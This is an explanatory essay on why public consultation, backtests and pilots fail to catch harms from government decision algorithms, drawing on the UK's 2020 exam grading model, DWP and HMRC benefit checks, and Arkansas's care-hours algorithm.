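# Why public consultation and review before launch miss failures that appear in use

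## What a review before launch can observe, and three ways a failure escapes it

Public bodies use algorithms to help decide what grade a student receives, whose benefit claim to investigate and who owes the state money. An algorithm here is any fixed procedure that turns data about a person into a score, grade or flag, and many involve no artificial intelligence. Officials usually review an algorithm before launch. They may consult the public, ask lawyers or statisticians for advice, estimate its effect on disadvantaged groups, run it on old cases or try it on a few new ones. Deployment is the later use of the algorithm on real cases, with consequences for the people concerned. Companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, also run checks before release.

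Passing such a review is weak evidence of how a system will do in use. In 2019 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions tested a model that scores housing benefit claims by how likely it is that the claimant's circumstances have changed. Staff at 16 councils reviewed claims in full and changed the award in 64% of the high-risk cases and 22% of the medium-risk ones. The department called the model "a good predictor" in its circular *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative re-launch* (2020). It then offered to pay councils nationwide to review the highest-scoring claims. Over the next three years only 37%, 34% and 37% of those claims turned out to be wrong, the Guardian reported in *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024).

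The 64% came from real claims. The Guardian gave no cause for the drop, but the sixteen pilot councils may have differed from the rest, and the pandemic may have affected the first year of national use. The reviews still returned £2.71 for every pound spent in 2021-22, so a finance officer and a tenant could reasonably disagree about whether the model failed. But anyone who approved the national rollout because of the 64% relied on a result that was not repeated in national use.

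A false positive is a person or case that a system flags wrongly, such as a tenant whose award was correct. In national use, 63 to 66 of every 100 housing benefit claims that the model flagged were false positives.

The base rate is the share of a population that has the property a system is meant to detect, such as an incorrect claim. When the base rate is low, even a good system can produce more false positives than true positives. If 2 claims in 100 are wrong, and the system flags both but also flags 5% of the others, about five in every seven people it flags have a correct claim.

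### The forms of review

The forms differ mainly in the material that reviewers have to work with, and that material limits what they can find.

| Form of review | What goes in | What comes out | What it cannot contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public consultation: an invitation to the public or affected groups to comment before a decision | A description of aims and rules | Opinions, objections, predictions | Results, since none exist yet |
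| Expert advice: the judgement of lawyers, statisticians or other specialists | A specification, sometimes the full method | A written opinion | Faults in data or procedures that nobody showed the experts |
| Equality impact assessment: a written estimate of how a policy will affect protected or disadvantaged groups | The policy and statistics about groups | Expected effects, group by group | The outcome for a particular person |
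| Backtest: a test on past cases whose outcomes are already known | Old data | An accuracy figure | New conditions, and people's reactions to a decision |
| Pilot: a limited live trial | A few real cases | A count of errors, costs and complaints | Most rare faults, and places or staff outside the trial |
| Pre-deployment evaluation: tests of what an AI model can do and how it behaves, before its release | Test questions, staged tasks, attempts to provoke bad behaviour | Scores and examples of failure | Uses that no tester thought of |

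The UK government's *Consultation Principles 2018* instruct departments to consult while plans are "at a formative stage", and not to ask about matters on which they already have a final view. Objections are more useful at this stage because the plan can still change, but officials have no output to show respondents. For example, respondents can judge whether a school's past results should count towards a pupil's grade, but they cannot see what grade the pupil would get.

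Officials can narrow a consultation further by choosing what to ask. In 2020 the four nations of the UK cancelled school exams and calculated grades with statistical models, then withdrew those grades after a public outcry. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, a review of the affair, found that where the exam regulators had tested public acceptability, they had mostly tested the process of calculating grades and not the impact on individuals. Respondents can still foresee some problems without seeing results. Someone who reads that a formula relies on a school's history can work out that it will treat a brilliant pupil at a weak school badly, and can object.

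Expert advice can identify a wider range of faults, because specialists can find some by reasoning alone. Legal advice is the clearest example, since lawyers can assess whether an agency has the power to raise a debt in a certain way without knowing how accurate the debts will be. Statistical advice depends more on how much of the method the advisers can examine and how many advisers there are. The exam regulators had plenty of expertise in qualifications, but the Office for Statistics Regulation found limited professional consensus among statisticians on the method. It thought a broader technical challenge might have helped, but accepted that time was short.

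An equality impact assessment usually uses group averages, which can stay the same while individuals lose a great deal. If ten students in each of two groups gain a grade they did not earn and another ten in each group lose a grade they did earn, the gap between the groups does not change, but forty students have the wrong grade. The exam regulators checked whether their models would widen attainment gaps between groups of students, and the gaps did not widen. Many people still believed that the grades had disadvantaged poorer students, and the Office for Statistics Regulation considered this belief a main cause of the anger.

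To run a backtest, developers take cases whose outcomes they know, hide the outcomes from the model, and count how many of its answers match. This is inexpensive and harms nobody, but it assumes that the model will receive the same kind of data in use as in the test, and that the recorded outcomes are right. The second assumption is shaky in fraud work, because an office knows the truth only about claims that somebody investigated. A model can do well on those claims and poorly on the kinds that nobody suspected.

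A headline figure from a backtest, such as 90% accuracy, also doesn't show whose results were wrong. Reading individual results would help, but the Office for Statistics Regulation found that the exam regulators did little of this before results day and relied on appeals to deal with problems afterwards.

A pilot is a borderline case of review before launch because it does affect people, though only a few. It lets officials see problems that data files don't record, such as confusing letters, busy phone lines and a claimant who cannot find the right document. It can also contradict earlier tests. In Amsterdam, a live pilot of a welfare fraud model showed bias in the opposite direction from the bias its developers had corrected.

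A pilot can be too small to reveal a rare fault. In 2024, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, ran a pilot that used travel records to find child benefit claimants who had moved abroad. HMRC suspended payments to 3,656 people, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). A fault that randomly affects one case in 10,000 has about a 69% chance of never appearing among that many. A larger pilot would reduce this problem, but it wouldn't help if the pilot had keener councils, more experienced staff or a higher base rate of incorrect claims than the rollout. The higher base rate alone would make the same model look better in the pilot than in the country as a whole.

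Pre-deployment evaluation of AI models borrows from several of these methods. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks, which are standard tests on a fixed set of tasks, and red-teaming, in which people or automated systems act as attackers to look for weaknesses. It treats field-testing, the study of a system in a real working environment, as a separate method, and this is the closest of the three to a pilot. Developers of a fraud model can at least collect past examples of its one task, but a general-purpose model has no fixed set of tasks to draw examples from. This is one reason why Bengio and colleagues write of an "evaluation gap" between performance in tests and behaviour in the world.

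### Three routes past a review

*The material reviewers saw did not reveal the failure.* The people England's exam regulator consulted in 2020 commented on rules months before any grades had been calculated. If better reviewers with more time would also have missed the failure given the same material, reviewers need different material, such as individual results or live cases, and another round of comments on the same document will achieve little.

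*Someone saw the failure coming and was overruled.* Australia's government went ahead with automated benefit debts after its lawyers had doubted their legal basis, and officials would have learned nothing more about that from further testing. In milder cases, officials notice a harm but misjudge its size. HMRC recognised in its equality impact assessment for the child benefit checks that some eligible families would have their payments suspended. It expected this to be a small administrative burden for them, the National Audit Office found, but many of those families later received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

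In hindsight, more failures seem to have escaped review this way than really did. A large consultation attracts all kinds of objections, so after a failure one of them will nearly always seem to have predicted it. An objection counts as a warning only if it described how the failure would happen and reached someone who could have acted on it. Even then, the officials who set it aside may have had reasonable grounds for doing so.

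*Officials introduced the failure after the review.* An agency may launch a different version of a system from the one reviewers approved. HMRC dropped an upfront check of payroll records between its pilot and its first rollout. In the pilot, this check had removed 12% of the matches before anyone lost a payment. The National Audit Office found that HMRC had no obligation to tell the board that had approved the rollout about the change. Even if every earlier judgement about the pilot had been sound, the families would have been no better off.

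A single failure can escape review in more than one of these ways. HMRC's staff knew that travel records could not establish where a person lived, and had included the payroll check for that reason, so dropping it was a late change that also ignored what the organisation already knew. Other failures are hard to classify. For example, nobody can say how the housing benefit shortfall escaped review without knowing why the share of wrong claims fell. Classifying failures is still worthwhile because each kind needs a different remedy: better evidence for reviewers, more power for people who object, or a new review after each change.

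### Collingridge's dilemma of control

The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that the first of these routes can never close completely. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his reasoning that early on, while people can still control a technology, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time those consequences are apparent, control "has become costly and slow". This happens because of what Collingridge called entrenchment. Other technologies and their users come to depend on the new one, so changing it means changing them as well.

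In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), Liebert and Schmidt distinguish three assumptions in Collingridge's argument: that a technology has an early and a late phase (time), that its effects are obscure in the early phase (knowledge), and that people can steer it early but not late (power). They add that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean.

The assumption that a technology is hard to change once it is in use holds only in part for decision algorithms, because software is easy to alter. HMRC changed its process within two to four weeks after problems with the child benefit checks began to emerge, but by then it had opened 23,794 enquiries. When a correction comes late, the main harm is what people have already suffered, such as a month without a payment or a lost university place.

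The assumption about knowledge also has critics. The *UCLA Law Review* article *Social Control of Technological Risks* points to four decades in which industrial countries cut pollution and made flying very safe, and concludes that the tension is real but much less disabling than its strongest version suggests. Control has gone better where a new technology does harm by a familiar mechanism, where engineers and operators can build precautions into equipment and routines, and where the risk comes from research rather than a widely used product. It has gone worse where the mechanism is new, where the harm depends on how people and institutions respond, or where the technology is a diffuse and poorly defined capability.

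By that standard, a benefit fraud model should be one of the easier cases, at least in part. Wrongly stopping someone's benefits is a known harm that reviewers can identify without a pilot. It is harder to predict how many people this will happen to, since that depends on staff, letters and claimants. Frontier models seem a harder case still, because "diffuse and weakly defined" describes them fairly well.

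Collingridge wanted people to make decisions they could easily correct once they learned they were wrong. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Genus and Stirling list the methods he proposed, which include keeping several options open, limiting entrenchment and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error. Liebert and Schmidt worry that applying his criteria strictly could stop the development of new technologies altogether. The criteria are less drastic when applied to a benefit check. When HMRC restarted its child benefit enquiries in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it suspended payments, so a family it had flagged by mistake could answer a letter and keep its income.

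## Consulting people on aims and rules before they can see results

In March 2020 the government closed England's schools to most pupils and cancelled that summer's exams. Students still needed GCSE grades, which most receive at 16, and A level grades, which most receive at 18 and universities use to decide admissions. Ofqual, the regulator of qualifications in England, planned to ask schools for the grade each student would probably have achieved in each subject, and for a ranking of the students in that subject from strongest to weakest. Exam boards would then adjust the schools' grades statistically, a step Ofqual called standardisation, so that a grade meant the same in every school and every year.

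Ofqual asked 42 questions about the plan in a consultation from 15 to 29 April. It received 12,623 completed forms and 62 responses by email. Its published analysis, *Exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020* (2020), lists responses from 4,325 parents and carers, 3,849 teachers responding individually, and 1,073 schools and colleges. Only 943 came from students in Year 11 or above, the year groups that normally sit these exams. About a million people take GCSEs, AS levels and A levels each year, so fewer than one in a thousand of those with most at stake took part. Ofqual acknowledged that the responses did not necessarily represent the public or any group within it.

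### Broad support for the aims, less for the rules

Respondents rated most proposals on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The table combines the two points at each end and leaves out those who chose the middle.

| Ofqual's proposal | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| The aims of standardisation | 89% | 5% |
| Collect a grade and a rank for each student from schools | 82% | 8% |
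| Emphasise a school's past results, given its students' earlier attainment | 54% | 33% |
| Ignore whether a school's results had been rising or falling | 45% | 27% |
| Bar students from challenging their rank | 50% | 38% |
| Accept appeals from schools only, not from individual students | 47% | 42% |
| Bar appeals against the statistical model or its results | 26% | 46% |
| Let schools appeal if an exam board used the wrong data | 90% | 4% |
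| Protect other students' grades when one student's appeal succeeds | 85% | 5% |

Even someone who stood to lose from the plan could support Ofqual's aims. Ofqual wanted to give students the grades they would most likely have achieved, treat schools and subjects alike, and avoid disadvantaging any social group. It also wanted a method that exam boards could run on time and people could understand. One school endorsed the aims fully and added that "achieving them will be incredibly difficult".

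Agreement fell as the questions became more concrete, but concreteness can't be the whole explanation, because the last two proposals in the table are as specific as any of the others and nearly everyone liked them. Respondents would have given up very little under those two proposals. Support was much weaker for rules that would take something away from a group, especially when respondents could tell that they belonged to it.

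This is clearest in the answers about appeals. Among schools and colleges, 91% agreed that students should not be able to challenge their rank, compared with fewer than 20% of students. The overall figure of 50% describes neither group and depends heavily on how many of each responded. Parents mostly sided with students, while teachers mostly sided with schools, often because they feared pressure or harassment from families.

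The wording of the questions may also have helped Ofqual win majorities for its proposals. The Consultation Institute's *The Algorithm blame-game; was it a flawed consultation?* (August 2020), by its founder, Rhion Jones, points out that the questions typically asked how far people agreed with Ofqual's preferred answer, sometimes after a passage arguing for it. Jones had seen worse, and thought the majorities might be genuine.

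### Why nobody could judge their own case

To predict their results, students needed to know the formula, their school's record, and the grade and rank their teachers had given them. Ofqual told schools to keep the grades and ranks confidential until results day, and exam boards could investigate a disclosure as malpractice. The formula did not exist yet, and Ofqual was still testing the accuracy of several models when it published its decisions in late May.

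People on every side of the proposal to bar appeals against the statistical model complained that they lacked the details to judge it. One local authority agreed with the proposal but wrote, "Until the statistical model is published it is difficult to judge the impact." A teachers' body said that nobody could answer the question properly without the final details. The regulator was asking people to give up appeals against a model they had not seen, and this was the only proposal on which it recorded significantly more disagreement than agreement.

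The public did not see the full method until results day in August. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's exam regulators held it back because they had little time, did not want to make students anxious, and worried about how early publication would affect the grades that schools submitted. The last concern was serious, because a school that knew how the exam boards would lower its grades could have raised them before submitting them. Ofqual could probably have released more than it did without encouraging this, but it had to withhold some details to keep schools from inflating their grades.

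The next year's consultation suggests how much it mattered in 2020 that people could not yet see the effects. In January 2021, after the government cancelled exams again, Ofqual and the Department for Education asked how schools should award grades. According to Ofqual (2021), they received 100,597 responses in two weeks, about eight times as many as in 2020. The Consultation Institute's *A year after the exam results debacle* (2021) reports that 48,871 students responded. The 2020 consultation drew 1,939 students of all ages. Other things had changed, including the publicity, but by then people had seen how a grading formula could affect students' plans.

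### The warnings, and what Ofqual did with them

Ofqual's analysis quotes hundreds of comments. Three of the warnings among them are directly relevant to what went wrong in August, when the government replaced the calculated grades with the ones schools had submitted.

Many people warned about small classes. A teacher in a special school wrote that about ten of its pupils took GCSEs each year and that results varied widely with those pupils' needs. Past results are a poor guide for such a small group because one or two unusual students can change the overall results. Ofqual accepted this and decided that the model should account for the larger error in predictions for small centres (its term for small schools and other exam sites) and might rely more on teachers' grades there. An explainer from Ofqual (2020) later described a sliding scale that gave teachers' grades more weight when fewer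 students at a school took a subject.

Respondents argued that students at a school that had improved under new leaders and teachers would be held to its earlier, worse results. They added that such schools often serve poor areas. Ofqual agreed that it would be desirable to reflect whether a school was improving or declining, but said it could not do so reliably because very few schools improve or decline steadily over three years. An independent analysis, FFT Education Datalab's *Trying to predict improvements in GCSE results* (2020), also found such trends hard to identify from the data Ofqual would have, which in some subjects covered a single year.

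Ofqual also considered letting improving schools submit evidence, but found problems with each kind. School inspection reports describe whole schools and contain little about results in a particular subject. Standardised aptitude tests don't measure knowledge of a subject, and many schools don't use them. Ofqual could find no reliable way to estimate how much a new teacher, a merger or a smaller overlap between Ramadan and the exam season would change grades. These objections were reasonable, but together they left schools that had improved with no way to show it.

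The third warning concerned strong students in weak schools. A parent who broadly supported the plan pointed out that a teacher cannot use a simple ranking to show how far one child is ahead of the class. The teacher can only rank the child first, and the school's past results determine what grade first place receives. A university made a similar point about talented students from disadvantaged backgrounds who were "the outliers in their centres".

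Ofqual conceded this warning almost completely. It wrote that a highly statistical model "cannot reflect the possibility of individual students doing better or worse" than the statistics would predict. Its main remedy was an extra round of exams in the autumn, too late for a student who needed the grade to start university in September. On 6 August, shortly before results, Ofqual's *Fairness in awarding* (2020) said that schools could appeal if they were worried about the model's effect on high-ability students whose expected results were out of line with the school's record. Ofqual therefore eventually acted on the warning, but appeals could help students only after they had received the wrong grade.

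### One respondent who asked for the numbers

The most detailed warning came from Jon Coles, a former senior official in the education department and chief executive of United Learning, a charity that runs dozens of state schools. He thought Ofqual was overestimating the risk from generous teachers and underestimating the risk from its own statistics. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published his response as *Awarding grades at GCSE and A level* (2025).

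Much of his case rested on Ofqual's own published data. Between 2018 and 2019, the share of pupils getting at least a grade 4 in GCSE English language, roughly a pass, changed by no more than 2.5 percentage points in only 1,335 of 3,927 schools. In art and design, it stayed within that range in 562 of 2,464. A model that held schools close to their past results would suppress much of this normal variation and lower the grades of students in schools that would have improved.

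Ofqual interpreted the same kind of data differently. It wrote in its decisions that the vast majority of larger schools show "small fluctuations" from year to year. The disagreement is partly about what counts as "small". A change of five percentage points looks minor on a national chart, but in a year group of 200 it moves ten pupils across a grade boundary. Coles acknowledged that some of the year-to-year changes in his figures may be due to differences in students' prior ability, which a model could allow for, but he thought it also possible that none are.

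Another of his arguments needs no data. Suppose a model gives a range for each school and is right 95% of the time. Even if every teacher grades perfectly, 5% of schools will fall outside their range, and an exam board that pulls them back inside will turn correct grades into wrong ones. No statistical method could distinguish these schools from schools that had been too generous. Ofqual said much the same in its decisions but drew the opposite conclusion, that giving more weight to teachers' grades would reward schools that had inflated them.

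This reflected a disagreement about values. Coles thought an unfairly low grade does far more harm than an unfairly high one, because a student can lose a university place over it. He therefore wanted Ofqual to let national results rise a little. Ofqual has a legal duty to keep standards consistent over time. In its evidence to the Covid inquiry, Ofqual (2025) said that this duty can conflict with its duty to promote public confidence, and that when the public finds the outcome unpalatable, its role is to explain. A regulator that sees its role this way will tend to treat a complaint about harsh results as a communication problem.

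Coles also asked Ofqual to test its model on the 2018 and 2019 exams and publish how many grades it would have changed. If the number was many thousands in the big subjects, he wrote, the model's validity was "clearly questionable".

Coles kept objecting after the consultation closed. On 10 July 2020 he wrote to Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, in a letter the inquiry catalogues as *Letter from Jon Coles (United Learning)* (2025). He thanked Ofqual's staff for their time and courtesy but said he still believed they were mistaken. He and Williamson met that month. Coles told the inquiry that Williamson thought he might be right but said "it's too late to do anything about it", according to Schools Week's *'It's too late to do anything'* (2025). An email by Williamson's adviser gives a milder version, in which Williamson concluded that no obvious route avoided all the problems and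 that any system would have winners and losers.

### Did the consultation miss the problem or bury it?

The consultation appears to have detected the danger, even though most people approved of most of the plan. The analysis shows that respondents told the body designing the method, months ahead, which groups would lose and why. Jones of the Consultation Institute concluded that the consultation had worked and that the critics' words "should have rung alarm bells for anyone with political nous".

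The other reading is that the consultation found the problem but the percentages obscured it. Ofqual's presentation of the results gives this some support. The second sentence of its announcement of the decisions (Ofqual, 2020) cited "Eighty two percent of the 12,623 respondents". In the analysis, the 82% who backed collecting grades and ranks were a share of the 11,024 people who had answered that question. Collecting this information from schools was also never the controversial part, but a minister who saw only the 82% figure would have thought the plan was popular.

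But Ofqual did not decide by majority. Respondents favoured allowing appeals against the model by 46% to 26%, but Ofqual went ahead with its ban and explained why. It left open only a possible exception for schools whose intake had changed. It also answered the minority's objections to using past results at length. Officials had read and understood the warnings, but they thought the alternatives would be unfair to more people.

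The comments gave no sense of scale. They referred to "some individuals" and "some schools", and no number of such comments adds up to an estimate. A consultation can establish that a formula will treat a certain kind of student badly, but not whether there are two thousand of them or two hundred thousand, and the decision to proceed may well depend on that number. Coles's request for a test on past results was therefore more useful than another hundred objections would have been.

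Officials also had to pick these warnings out from many others. The same analysis contains long passages about teachers' bias against ethnic minority pupils, home-educated students who might get no grade, and the difficulty of ranking 200 people in one subject. An exam board and a teachers' union supported Ofqual's refusal to use trends.

Jones suggests that publishing the analysis before the decisions would have been a modest improvement. Ofqual published its 179-page analysis together with its 27 pages of decisions, and he suspects that ministers' advisers relied on the shorter document. If the analysis had come out first, more people would have had a reason to read it while the decisions were still open.

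### The legal duty to consider what people say

English law sets minimum standards for public consultation, known as the Gunning principles. They come from *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning*, a 1985 case about school closures, and the UK Supreme Court endorsed them in 2014 in *R (Moseley) v Haringey*. A public body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons and information for people to respond intelligently, allow them adequate time, and conscientiously take their responses into account before it decides.

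The last of these requires a decision-maker to engage with the substance of the responses with an open mind. The decision-maker need not agree with respondents or follow the majority. Jones gives the example of *Kohler*, a 2018 case about the closure of Wimbledon police station. Officers from the station had apparently saved a man's life during a serious assault, and he had made a significant submission against closing it. The court ruled the decision unlawful because London's deputy mayor had not conscientiously considered his submission.

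Jones thought the government would quite possibly have lost a challenge on the same ground if it had defended the 2020 grades. That seems doubtful for Ofqual, which set out the main objections in its decisions and explained why it rejected them. Courts don't usually ask for much more. The duty to give enough information looks like a stronger basis for a claim, since respondents had to comment on a model that nobody could show them. A court would also have weighed the emergency, however. No court had to decide, because the government reversed its position.

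### A notice that left out the algorithm

Ofqual told people in advance that it would use a statistical model, but people with severe disabilities in Arkansas learned about theirs when their care hours fell. The state's Medicaid programme, which provides health care to people on low incomes, pays for attendants who help disabled people get out of bed, eat and wash at home. Until the end of 2015, nurses assessed each person and set the weekly hours using their own judgement. From January 2016 the state used an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs, which sorted people into 23 groups based on their answers to a long questionnaire. Each person's group determined their hours, and nurses could no longer change them.

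The Verge reported in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, had her help cut from 56 hours a week to 32. The average cut was 43% for the people who sued the state in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

Like most American states, Arkansas requires its agencies to publish notice of a new rule and invite comments before adopting it. The department had published a notice about its new home-care programme, but the plaintiffs complained that the notice omitted the change that mattered to them, which was that an algorithm would replace the nurses' discretion over hours. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the department from cutting the plaintiffs' hours by this method, accepting that they faced irreparable harm and were likely to win on the question of notice. In May 2018 a trial judge ruled that the department had adopted the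 method unlawfully and barred its use.

The courts did not find that the algorithm allocated care badly, and the state could in principle have readopted the same formula after proper notice. But proper notice would have told nurses, patients and their lawyers about the change and given them a chance to ask how many people would lose hours, and how a person who could not get out of bed alone would manage with 24 fewer hours a week.

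### What lay participants can and cannot contribute

Some researchers have gone beyond notices and questionnaires and let the people affected help design an algorithm. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a nonprofit organisation that delivers donated food to local charities. Each donation has to be assigned to a charity, and a nearby one may be less needy than a distant one. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each built a small model of how they would make that trade-off, partly by choosing between pairs of imaginary recipients. The models' outputs were then counted as votes on each delivery. Participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs, and the resulting algorithm distributed food more fairly. The process also exposed inconsistencies in how staff had been making the decisions.

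That project had advantages Ofqual lacked. Its participants knew the service from experience, and they were judging specific cases. Choosing between two charities is much easier than saying whether "an approach which emphasises historical evidence" will be fair. The stakes were also lower, and nobody had much to gain by manipulating the formula.

Asking for preferences has limits even when the questions are good. In *What If I Don't Like Any of the Choices?* (2020), Samantha Robertson and Niloufar Salehi studied the algorithms that assign children to state schools. They argue that a system built to satisfy individual preferences can hold back social justice, because people choose among the options they are given, and those options may be unfair. They would still use preferences as a signal, but alongside forms of participation that let people say more. Ofqual's consultation had the same limit.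 Respondents who wanted teachers' grades to stand could answer "disagree" to the questions on standardisation and explain their view in a comment box, but no question offered their alternative.

Mona Sloane and colleagues, in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), warn of "participation-washing", in which a company or agency cites the people it involved as proof that its system is legitimate, without having given them real influence. Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed published projects in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) and found that most consulted people on limited aspects of a system. Few let participants decide whether to build the system at all, which is often the question they most want to discuss. Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients and advocates, for example, opposed the city's welfare fraud model altogether.

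Lay participants are good at some things that experts do badly. They know facts that are missing from the data, such as a change of head teacher or the ten pupils in a special school. They can say which errors do the most harm, a question on which statisticians have no special authority. Even without technical training, they can sometimes see how a rule would lead to an unfair result, as the parent who worried about rankings did. But they cannot estimate how often that result will occur, and neither can experts who have only a description to work from.

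Ofqual could have narrowed this gap by doing roughly what Coles asked. It could have published how many grades a draft model would have changed in 2019, broken down by type of school, without revealing the formula or showing any school how to exploit it. Respondents still would not have known their own grades, but they could have said whether that number of wrong grades was acceptable.

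## Testing a grading model on past exams with better inputs than it would have in use

Jon Coles had asked Ofqual to run its model on past exams and say how many grades it would have changed. Ofqual ran such a test in the spring of 2020 but published the results only on 13 August, the day A level students received their grades. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a report of more than 300 pages, describes the test and the model. When Ofqual used the model to predict the 2019 exams, about 61% of its A level predictions matched the student's actual grade. Even that figure overstated the accuracy to expect in 2020, because the test gave the model information that nobody would have that year.

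### From a school's past results to a student's grade

The model started from the assumption that students would do about as well in a subject as earlier students at the same school, after allowing for any difference in ability between the two groups. Exam boards measured ability by results in earlier exams, which were GCSEs for A level students and tests at the end of primary school for GCSE students. For each subject at each school, the boards took six steps.

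1. They found the grades that the school's earlier students had achieved, over three years for A levels and one or two for most GCSEs.
2. They calculated what those earlier students would have achieved if they had done as well as students across the country with the same prior attainment.
3. They looked up the prior attainment of the 2020 students.
4. They repeated the calculation in step 2 for the 2020 students.
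5. They adjusted the school's past grades by the difference between the two calculations, which gave the share of each grade for 2020.
6. They handed out those grades in the order in which teachers had ranked the students.

For the calculations in steps 2 and 4, exam boards sorted students nationally into ten bands by prior attainment and counted the grades in each band. In Ofqual's example, 78.6% of students in the top band got at least an A, compared with 1.1% in the bottom band.

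Step 5 uses a short formula, which exam boards applied separately to each grade at each school:

P = c + r × (q − p)

- P is the percentage of the school's 2020 students who should get that grade or a higher one.
- c is the percentage of its earlier students who did.
- p is the percentage that the national pattern predicts for the earlier students.
- q is the percentage that the national pattern predicts for the 2020 students.
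- r is the share of students whose prior attainment the boards could trace, among the earlier students or the 2020 students, whichever share is lower.

If the boards could trace nobody, r is zero and the school's past results carry over unchanged. In Ofqual's example, 42.7% of a school's earlier students had got a B or higher. The national pattern predicted 38.3% for them and 43.7% for the 2020 students, a difference of 5.4 percentage points. With r at 0.89, P is 42.7 + 0.89 × 5.4, or 47.5%, and 17 of the school's 35 students got at least a B.

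The formula does not use teachers' grades, and it counts a student's own earlier results only as part of the group's. Ofqual had considered predicting each student's grade from that student's record. It decided that past results and grades were too weakly correlated (0.57 to 0.71 at A level, where 1 is a perfect match), and it thought people might see the practice as profiling. But the method it chose made each student's grade depend heavily on how other people had done at the same school in earlier years.

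After the six steps, exam boards gave each student a notional mark and moved the grade boundaries nationally to bring each subject's results close to a national prediction. This could still change the grade of a student near a boundary.

### The student ranked last

Suppose 20 students at a school are taking an A level that 60 students took there over the previous three years. Of those 60, 5% got an A*, 15% an A, 30% a B, 30% a C, 15% a D and 5% a U (ungraded, a fail). The new students have the same prior attainment as the old ones, so q equals p and the past percentages apply unchanged. The student ranked first gets an A*, the next three an A, the next six a B, the next six a C, the next three a D and the last a U.

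The teacher may have expected all 20 to pass, and may have been right, but the teacher's grades had no influence in a class this large. Under Ofqual's rounding rule, the lowest-ranked of 20 students fails whenever the predicted failure rate is above 2.5%, so two failures among the 60 earlier students would have been enough. The national adjustment could have given this student a pass only if exam boards had halved the notional mark for an E.

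The same thing happens at the top of the class. If nobody at the school has got an A* in three years and prior attainment has not changed, P for an A* is zero, and the best student gets an A unless the national adjustment raises the grade. The parent who worried about rankings foresaw this during the consultation.

### The rule for small classes

Ofqual's sliding scale for small classes, which gave teachers' grades more weight, depended on the harmonic mean of two numbers, the students taking the subject in 2020 (a) and the students in the historical data (b):

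N = 1 ÷ (0.5/a + 0.5/b)

If N was below 5, students received their teachers' grades. If N was above 15, they received the model's grades. Between 5 and 15, the weight on the teachers' grades was (15 − N) ÷ 10, so it fell steadily from 100% to zero as N rose.

With the threshold at 15, teachers' grades could have no weight in a class of only ten. If a school had the same number of A level students every year, three years of history made N one and a half times the class size. A class of three therefore kept its teachers' grades, while in a class of eight, N was 12 and the teachers' grades had a weight of 30%.

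Ofqual expected teachers to be generous, so it knew that small classes would gain. It could have lowered grades in larger classes to keep the national results level, but it refused to disadvantage those students because others had gained. To estimate how far results would rise, it simulated teachers who moved 30% of the students at each grade up to the next one, a figure from the high end of the published research. Applied to all A levels, that would have raised the share of grades at A or above by about 8 percentage points. The grades that teachers submitted in June 2020 would have raised it by 12.5 points, from 25.2% to 37.7%.

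### Predicting 2019 with the answers partly filled in

The 2020 exams never took place, so Ofqual and the exam boards tested the model on 2019 results instead. They compared 11 variants on four A levels and four GCSEs, using schools' past results only from the years before 2019, and counted how often each variant predicted a student's exact grade. The variant Ofqual chose got 65.7% of grades right in A level biology and 50.0% in French, compared with 38.0% and 36.0% for the weakest variant.

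A modified version, which relied less on past results where a school had few past students, scored slightly higher than the standard version in all eight subjects, by at most 1.7 percentage points. Ofqual still chose the standard version because its errors were less closely linked to the kinds of students a school had.

All the variants needed a rank order of the students at each school. Teachers had not ranked their students in 2019, so Ofqual ranked them by their marks in the same exams whose results the model was supposed to predict. It wrote that the "only limitation" of this was that some students had the same mark, but later in the report it said that its accuracy figures assumed teachers' rankings were correct.

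This assumption matters a great deal because small ranking errors can cause many wrong grades. Suppose the model predicts exactly the right number of each grade for the class of 20. With the true rank order, it gets every student's grade right. But if the teacher swaps the two students on either side of each of the five grade boundaries, ten students get the wrong grade and accuracy falls to 50%. Few teachers would make this mistake at every boundary, but students next to each other in a ranking are often almost equally good, so some mistakes of this kind were certain.

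Ofqual tested the model with students ranked by their final exam marks. Those marks depended partly on luck, such as who slept badly, which questions came up and how strict the examiner was. Even a teacher who knew the students perfectly could not have predicted this luck, and so could not have matched the ranking used in the test.

The backtest therefore made the model look more accurate than it would be in use, but the results don't show by how much. One way to find out would have been to add plausible errors to the 2019 rankings and run the test again.

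Ofqual thought that other features of the test made the model look worse than it was. For most GCSE subjects, the test used one year of past results, while the real calculation would use two. Ofqual estimated the effect at about 1.5 percentage points, which seems reasonable, but it doesn't apply to A levels, where the test used the full three years.

The test also left out the special rule for small classes, which relied more on teachers' grades. This omission makes the results too pessimistic only if teachers' grades were more accurate than the model in those classes. They may have been, but Ofqual had no data to test this and said that nobody could validate methods that relied more on teachers' grades.

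The backtest was still a fair way to choose between the 11 variants, because all of them used the same unrealistic rankings. It was much less suitable for deciding whether the best variant was good enough to use.

### Accuracy by subject and class size

After choosing the model, Ofqual tested it on 55 A levels and 22 GCSE subjects. The table gives a selection.

| Subject | Students in test | Exact grade | Within one grade |
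|---|---|---|---|
| A level history | 47,044 | 67.9% | 98.6% |
| A level biology | 63,580 | 65.0% | 98.1% |
| A level maths | 83,898 | 60.6% | 96.1% |
| A level French | 7,589 | 49.7% | 91.7% |
| A level German | 2,857 | 42.1% | 87.0% |
| A level Italian | 799 | 26.7% | 75.0% |
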